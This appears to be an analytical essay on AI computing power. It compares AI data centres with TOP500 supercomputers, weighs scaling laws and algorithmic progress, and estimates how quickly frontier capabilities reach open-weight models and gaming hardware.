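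The 500 machines together perform 19.57 exaflop/s, only 4.4% more than in June. ITPro reports that AI companies' purchases have made memory and other components hard for others to get. The AI boom has thus made scientific machines harder to build, even though better chips benefit both scientific and AI machines.

ITPro also reports Epoch AI's November count of the largest known AI data centres, which together had the computing power of 15.8 million H100s. The count covers only the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked, although Tom's Hardware describes a similar number, "15 million", as the capacity of the whole world. Epoch AI later estimated that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%. That would put the world total at about 34 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to more than 50 million.

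These figures cannot be compared directly with the TOP500's. An H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the advertised maximum of one H100, so 15.8 million of them have a theoretical maximum of 3.1 × 10^22 operations per second. The TOP500 total is the sum of measured speeds in 64-bit arithmetic. Dividing the first total by the second suggests that the AI sites are 1,600 times as powerful as the supercomputers, but most of that factor comes from the difference in units.

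Microsoft's Eagle allows a fairer estimate because it is on the TOP500 list and contains H100s. Its theoretical 8-bit speed is about 52 times its Linpack score. If every machine on the list had the same ratio, all 500 together would equal about half a million H100s, or a third of Colossus 2 alone. This probably overestimates the supercomputers, since machines without low-precision hardware have much lower ratios (Fugaku's is about 10). The AI sites therefore have far more computing power than the whole TOP500 by any reasonable conversion, but by a factor closer to 30 than to 1,600.

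H100-equivalents don't account for memory or the links between chips. Epoch AI has also tried to measure how many requests a chip can serve when a model works through long tasks. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip power grew 4.6-fold in a year", 2026) reports that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the capacity but only half of the speed. When Epoch AI checked its predictions against a real system, however, the chips served only about half as many requests as expected.

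A data centre is not necessarily one machine. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds that a site may run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. TOP500's organisers similarly describe a shift from "capability systems to capacity systems". A capability system solves one problem that smaller machines cannot, while a capacity system handles many ordinary jobs. Much of the growth may therefore be in capacity rather than the capability that the large-machine view is about.

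### Owners and tenants

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. It found that Google owned the most, mainly because of the TPU chips it designs for itself. TOP500's organisers repeat the 71% figure, and Pilz and colleagues include Epoch AI staff, so most of the public evidence about who owns AI hardware relies on one organisation's methods.

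The companies best known for their AI models often rent the machines they use. OpenAI uses machines that belong mostly to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic is also listed as the user of the original Colossus, which its competitor xAI built. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI owned most of the computing power it used.

A researcher at Epoch AI guessed that three of the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the roughly 16 million then in operation. These developers evidently care more about having access to a very large machine than about owning one.

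Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks, with the rest going to land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, and the 99 sites in a later edition of the database, which total 15.7 gigawatts, cost about $600 billion. The estimate for any single site is rough because the model applies the same price per gigawatt to all of them.

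American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of the country's GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five large owners would soon be investing more cash than their businesses bring in, and would then need savings or loans to keep building at the same rate. In August, after studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of money was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

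### Governments try to catch up

Governments paid for the leading machines until about 2022, and several now want to catch up. In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which directed the US Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. The platform is meant for training scientific AI models and for having AI systems help plan and run experiments. A month earlier, the department had announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory. Measured by 8-bit speed, Solstice would equal roughly 230,000 H100 chips, less than a sixth of Colossus 2's total.

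The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and aimed to raise €20 billion for them from public and private sources. At €4 billion or more each, they would cost several times as much as El Capitan but perhaps a tenth as much as Colossus 2. Europe is also still buying public machines of a more traditional size. ITPro reports a €387 million contract for one, Lumi-AI, about 1% of the estimated cost of Colossus 2.

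Both programmes depend on companies for chips and some of their funding. At the sizes announced, neither would give a government the largest machine. They could still matter a great deal to scientists, who now have to compete with commercial buyers.

China's LineShine is the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, but experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) thought it might be better evidence of Beijing's desire for self-sufficiency than of its position in AI. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, which makes large AI machines there slower to build and more expensive. Government policy has limited the size of these machines more than government spending has increased it.

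### What the largest machine is worth to its owner

Commercial investment in computing has outgrown government programmes, as Moravec expected. El Capitan and Frontier cost about $600 million each, a small fraction of what the largest company sites cost. But the evidence is against his expectation that the decisive machines would be cheap enough for ordinary researchers. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand AI chips, even briefly, can cost more than academic researchers can afford. They also cite a finding that universities' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

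The large-machine view is right about how large the machines are and how willing companies are to pay for them. Its claim that the owner of the largest machine will reach human-level AI first is harder to support. Five sites with five different owners held the record for computing power between August 2024 and May 2026, and Colossus 2 has since taken it. Colossus 2 has about 1.45 times the computing power of the second-largest site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene. If the record doubles every seven months, that lead amounts to less than four months, and the fifth-largest site is less than seven months behind. The ranking of the sites is also uncertain, because one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

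Pilz and colleagues also found that, from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. Developers need much of this extra speed for experiments and serving customers, and some training runs may be larger than outsiders know. But if a developer with the tenth-largest machine already knew how, it could apparently have carried out the final training of the largest known models.

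## How much of AI progress comes from larger computations

A very large machine gives its owner an advantage only if larger computations produce better models. Researchers have tested this by training small models of increasing size and by comparing hundreds of finished models. The results leave little doubt that more computation improves a model, but researchers disagree about how much of the progress since 2012 came from computation and how much from better methods and data.

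### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and *L* is the average over a large body of text. A scaling law is an equation that relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs, usually in the form

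*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. *A* and *B* set how much extra loss comes from a limited model and limited text, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly that loss shrinks as *N* and *D* grow.

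Training compute *C* is about 6*ND* FLOPs. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to change the parameters. With a fixed *C*, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. If *a* equals *b*, it is best to increase model size and text by the same factor, so ten times the compute should go to a model 3.2 times as large (√10) trained on 3.2 times as much text. The loss above *E* is then proportional to *C*^(−*a*/2).

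In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent on *C* of 0.093 for small models, with *E* at 1.9. A model with a loss of 2.9 typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 18. Ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above *E* by 19%, from 1.0 to 0.81, and raises the typical probability to about 1 in 15. Halving that part would take about 1,700 times the compute. It would take about 90 times the compute with an exponent of 0.154, which other researchers had found using different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens.

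A lower loss is useful only if it makes the model better at something. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured the effect of training compute on scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. After adjusting for lucky guesses, it found that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2. A score of 50% would rise to about 69%, and a score of 80% would rise to about 90%.

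### How the advice to developers changed

Developers use the equation to decide how to divide their compute between parameters and text, and the recommended split has changed twice. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models, and recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced this advice to errors in the experiments: the models were very small, the parameter count left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and the warm-up phase at the start of training was the same length for every model size.

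In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who followed the 2020 advice at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

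Developers no longer follow the 2022 rule closely either, because it minimises only training compute. A smaller model trained on more text can reach the same loss and needs less compute for each use. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that developers now train frontier models up to 100 times past the 2022 optimum for this reason.

Developers have kept increasing training compute through these changes. Epoch AI's Sevilla and Roldán found in 2024 that the training compute of notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year.

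### Dividing the credit between compute and methods

New models usually combine better methods with larger computations, so researchers can't directly measure how much each contributes. Instead, they estimate how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the test's difficulty, along an S-shaped curve, and fitted both quantities to 1,324 scores. They then assumed that

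capability = *k* ln(*C*) + *b*

where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. (This *b* is unrelated to the exponent in the scaling law.) To measure *k*, they needed models that differ only in compute. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes made by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, each year.

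The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, so methods and data account for a little over half of the increase. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to explain the rest, which is close to Sevilla and Roldán's figure. But the estimate depends heavily on *k*. The estimated yearly gain from methods is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and 20-fold using only the Llama 3.1 models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

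They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They had too little data to test this, but Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training small models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and others, 2024) implied that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain this result, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Together, the innovations made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total efficiency gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

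They then trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes. The older kind, the LSTM, reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This happens whenever the newer method has a larger exponent. If loss above *E* falls as *C*^(−*p*) with the old method and as *C*^(−*q*) with the new one, the old method needs compute in proportion to *C*^(*q*/*p*) to match the new one. The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor that grows as *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1), which becomes very large over many powers of ten even if *p* and *q* differ only slightly.

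Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical amount of computation for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between parameters and training text reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and all other innovations by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain would be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain the researchers expect from ten years of hardware improvement under Moore's law.

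If this is right, the most valuable idea in the field since 2012 mainly helped people with large computers. It would also weaken the contrast between the large-machine view and the software view, because a researcher with a small machine could have invented the transformer without seeing how much better it was. But the result is extrapolated from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOPs, and it depends on a straight line continuing for five more powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results. When they varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

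Better training text is another possible explanation for the missing gains. Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOPs. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They think work on model design still mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible by preventing calculations from becoming unstable and chips from running out of memory. They also expect careful filtering of text to matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text as well as good.

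The table compares the main estimates of the yearly gain from methods and data. A threefold gain means a developer needs a third as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same result.

| Source | Basis | Yearly gain (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOPs | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
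| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published language models | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on 38 tests | 6-fold (1 to 50) |

In February 2026 Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. This includes gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after its initial training on general text. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and doubted that new algorithms alone could explain such a rate, since GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would then differ a millionfold in efficiency. He thought much of the gain came from better data and methods that work better at scale.

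Some of the measured gain in efficiency may also be an error in how compute is counted. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and was trained with about 3% of the compute. Estimates of efficiency usually count only the small model's training, so a saving that depends on an earlier, larger computation looks like progress in methods.

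### Whether companies have a "secret sauce"

If compute matters as much as these studies suggest, differences in compute should explain why some companies' models are better than others. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They attributed each model's score to its training compute, its release period, its developer and a remainder specific to the model. They used the release period to represent methods shared across the field, and the developer to represent a company's private methods, or "secret sauce".

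Across all the models, training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half remained unexplained. Among the best models, compute seemed to account for 80–90% of performance. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Microsoft ranked near the top, though it trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by other models. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

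The figure for the best models comes from comparing Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between them. This probably overstates how fast the frontier moved, because Llama 2-70B was already behind it. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with 114 for Llama 2-70B. The index combines many tests using Ho and colleagues' method. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. The figure Mertens and colleagues used, about 4 × 10^27 FLOPs, appears to be one of the outside estimates they describe as very uncertain.

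GPT-4.5 also scored lower than their equation predicts for so much compute. With Llama 2-70B as the baseline, its score is what one would expect from about 1/44 of the estimated compute. OpenAI may have trained it inefficiently, or the compute estimate may be far too high.

A slower rate of growth changes the result considerably. At 4.1-fold a year, training compute would have grown about tenfold between the middle of Mertens and colleagues' first period and the middle of their last. They found that shared methods became 7.5 times as efficient in the same time, so compute and shared methods would have contributed about equally, much as Ho and colleagues found. Compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues left out the models with outside estimates, so it seems reasonable to put its share at around half or somewhat more. This estimate doesn't cover reasoning models, which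 they excluded.

### Two models from public supercomputers

Government-funded supercomputers have allowed teams outside the leading companies to train large models. In 2022 BigScience, an international collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Training the model's 176 billion parameters on 366 billion tokens took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier.

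BLOOM nevertheless performed worse than GPT-3 in English. Researchers at Bloomberg reported that BLOOM scored 39% and GPT-3 44% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. In 2023 Meta reported 47% for LLaMA-13B, which was trained with a fifth of BLOOM's compute. BLOOM had about 2 training tokens per parameter, a tenth of what the 2022 rule recommends. Under that rule, the same compute would have trained a model of 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since BigScience built BLOOM for 46 human languages and the test is in English. Even so, the size of the French machine was not BLOOM's main weakness.

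Apertus was trained on much more text than BLOOM. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, after training it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, 16 times BLOOM's total. Meta had trained Llama 3.1-70B with almost the same number of parameters and tokens a year earlier. That model scores 125 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month before Apertus, scores 150. If Apertus performs about as well as Llama 3.1-70B, as its size suggests, it was about 25 points behind the frontier.

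Alps could have supported a larger run, because the Swiss team used at most 4,096 of its more than 10,000 AI chips. The team also left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to use it. A public supercomputer was enough to produce a useful model in both 2022 and 2025. But its users lacked a good training recipe in 2022, and by 2025 they probably also lacked the data, post-training and repeated attempts that companies could afford.

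### DeepSeek and GPT-5

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of skill making up for a smaller computation. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, five months after Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute as Meta. DeepSeek-V3 still scores higher on Epoch AI's index, 133 against 129, although the margins of error overlap.

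Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Using all its parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation.

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of owning the machine, but many people took it as the price of a leading AI model. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $70 million at the $35,000 per chip that xAI spent on Colossus. A company starting from nothing would have needed more than $5.6 million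 to make DeepSeek-V3, but not one of the world's largest machines.

A month later DeepSeek released R1, made by training DeepSeek-V3 to reason through problems at length. R1 scores almost 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek later put the cost of this extra training at $294,000, again excluding the earlier experiments. By that accounting, spending 5% more on training improved the score by more than the tenfold difference in compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama did.

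Something similar happened with OpenAI's frontier models. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and GPT-4.5 scores 138. Ho writes in his review that GPT-5 also used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, released a month before it, and performed about as well. If these outside estimates are even roughly right, the largest training run did not produce the best model in 2025, and owning the largest machine did not guarantee having the best model.

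Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-5 was that improving a model by teaching it to reason in post-training had become cheaper than making the first stage of training larger, and that a smaller model made post-training faster. This would give OpenAI a reason to move compute from the first stage to post-training, but it doesn't imply that the company needed less compute overall.

### Compute outside the final training run

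The compute figure for a training run excludes the compute the model later uses to answer questions. Producing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10 for DeepSeek-V3. An answer of 100 tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^12 operations, and one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The model would have to produce about 4.5 billion of these longer answers to use as much compute as its training did.

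Longer reasoning has been worth the extra computation. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models improved performance on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more training compute would have. Since those models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

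Larger computations have also kept the cost of top performance high. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. But the total cost of running a model through a test has stayed flat or risen, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. For some models, one pass through SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, costs thousands of dollars.

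The other large omission is experiments. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments that guided later development, rather than for serving customers or training the models it released. Some of those experiments have to be large. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Vinge's argument about false starts applies here, since OpenAI may have been able to train GPT-5 with a modest final run only because it had enough computing power for many unsuccessful ones.

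Experiments therefore help explain why companies keep buying machines much larger than any known training run requires. They also mean that the published cost of a successful model can understate the cost of developing it. If a company tests 50 ideas at $1 million each and then trains its model for $5 million, the published cost of $5 million is one eleventh of the $55 million that a competitor without those results would have to spend.

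### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, concluded from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had first tried to build human knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computation overtook theirs. He considered the lesson bitter because it made so much careful work irrelevant.

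Sutton's reasoning in the essay depends on computation becoming cheaper, though people often cite it in support of ever larger machines. He argued that researchers plan as though their computing power will stay the same, when they will have far more of it in slightly more time than a typical project takes. In this respect he agrees with Moravec, since falling prices help every researcher, not just the owners of the largest machines.

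Training compute has since grown 4.1-fold a year, while the speed that a dollar buys in a leading AI supercomputer has risen about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware accounts for about a fifth of the growth in training compute, and most of the rest came from companies spending more. Sutton's rule may still hold if computation continues to get cheaper, but spending cannot keep growing so much faster than the economy.

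The transformer fits Sutton's rule well. It contains very little knowledge of language, and its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The need for carefully selected text seems to count against the rule, because choosing what a model reads adds human judgement to it. But the selection is becoming automatic. Patel and Han describe recent collections whose makers trained a program to predict which text would improve a model, which is the kind of general method Sutton recommended.

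### Hooker's case that scaling is slowing

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research lab, disputes that more computation reliably produces better models. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing, and that simply enlarging a model brings diminishing returns. Part of her evidence is that small models keep outperforming much larger ones from a year or so earlier.

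On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3-8B scores 116 and Falcon-180B, which is seven months older and has 22 times as many parameters, scores 112. The gap in training compute is much smaller, with Llama 3-8B using about a fifth as much as Falcon, because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Size still seems to help, since Llama 3-70B, from the same generation and trained on the same amount of text, scores 123.

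Her claim about diminishing returns has better support. Under a scaling law, each equal reduction in loss already takes more compute than the last, but some test results flatten faster than a simple logarithmic rule would suggest. The index rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but by fewer than 5 per tenfold increase between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference when they divided the major developers' models into a smaller and a larger half. Ten times the compute added 1.10 to the log-odds of a right answer for the smaller models and only 0.47 for the larger ones. Starting from a score of 50%, a smaller model would reach 75% and a larger one 61%.

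Neither result is conclusive. The index has a margin of error of several points, and much of the compute data for the largest commercial models is guesswork. Random errors in those data would make compute look less effective than it is.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped train the 2012 network that won the ImageNet competition and later became chief scientist of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. He had already founded a company that depends on research succeeding where scaling alone would not.

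Improvement in capabilities has not slowed so far. The top score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162 in June 2026. Ho wrote in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. This supports Hooker's and Sutskever's doubts about the value of simply making models larger. Developers may still need large computers, however, because post-training, long reasoning and experiments all use computing power that the figures for training runs leave out.

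## How quickly new capabilities reach cheap hardware

Developers may need very large computers to create a new capability, but other people can soon run it on much smaller ones. This pattern is the strongest modern argument for the cheap-hardware view. Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive only when cheap machines were fast enough. Someone who holds his view today can concede that a giant machine will reach human-level AI first, but argue that this matters little if a computer costing a few thousand dollars does the same work a year later.

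### What one gaming card can run

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. An RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, has 29.8 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes). They set aside 2 gibibytes for supporting software and 6.6 for the intermediate results that a model stores while it handles about 8,000 tokens of text, which leaves 21.2 for the parameters. Each parameter takes up 0.54 bytes (4 bits plus a small overhead), so the card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. For the older RTX 4090 they used a limit of 28 billion.

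They then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small models over time and another to the scores of the best models overall. On average, the small models' line trailed by 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, and 6.3 months on an index that includes both tests. It trailed by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 appeared, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, slightly outscored it on LM Arena. GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters by an outside estimate, 67 times as many as Gemma 2.

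The real lag may be longer than the lag in test scores. Somala and Emberson warn that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, which raises their scores more than it improves their other work. The lag is longer in the voting results, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Long reasoning also takes up memory. At 20,000 tokens, the intermediate results fill 15 gibibytes, which by the same arithmetic leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

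Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, had no newer version of this study in late November 2026, but scores that Epoch AI published in May allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model small enough to run on an RTX 5090 when compressed to 4 bits. It scores 145 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. That lag is within the 2025 range, although the score has a margin of error of several points and the compression would probably lower it a little.

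One forecast implies a longer wait. In *The Desktop Frontier*, presented at a 2026 engineering conference, Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would match GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and was behind the best closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. If both figures are right, a gaming card will be able to do what GPT-5.4 could do in March 2026 about 21 months later. Osman founded a company that works on local AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the wait.

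### Open-weight models of any size

Most of the newer research compares closed models with open-weight models of any size. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date when no available model was significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

The test was generous to open models, counting one as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raised the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, so the open models were keeping pace without catching up.

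Edwards and Emberson say the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot practise on, and because the leading companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post from the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. According to the post, private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

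An open-weight model may still need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). Even at 0.54 bytes each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes, the memory of 47 RTX 5090s. A company or university could afford such a machine, but few households could. The four-month lag therefore measures how soon anyone with a server can run a capability, and the lag for a $1,000 "brain" like Moravec's is longer.

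### Cyberattack skills as a test case

Governments have measured the lag most carefully for computer security, where it affects how long defenders have to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

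A model can be close to the leaders in general but far behind them in one field, as Kimi K3 is in cybersecurity. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that it rivalled the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested its security skills. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

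| Comparison | Period or date | Lag behind the best models |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card, test scores | To August 2025 | 6 to 7 months |
| One gaming card, user votes | To August 2025 | 12 months |
| Open-weight, Epoch AI's index | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight, Epoch AI's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open-weight, security (AISI) | June 2026 model | 4 to 7 months |
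| Open-weight, furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight, security (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures come from different tests, so small differences between the rows mean little. But every lag is positive, and almost all are under a year.

### Prices for the same performance

People who do not own the hardware can rent access to a model. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of the same performance fell five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, work that costs $1,000 today will cost between $1 and $8 in three years. The paper priced whole tests instead of single tokens, because newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens. From April 2024 onwards, it used the cheapest available supplier for each model.

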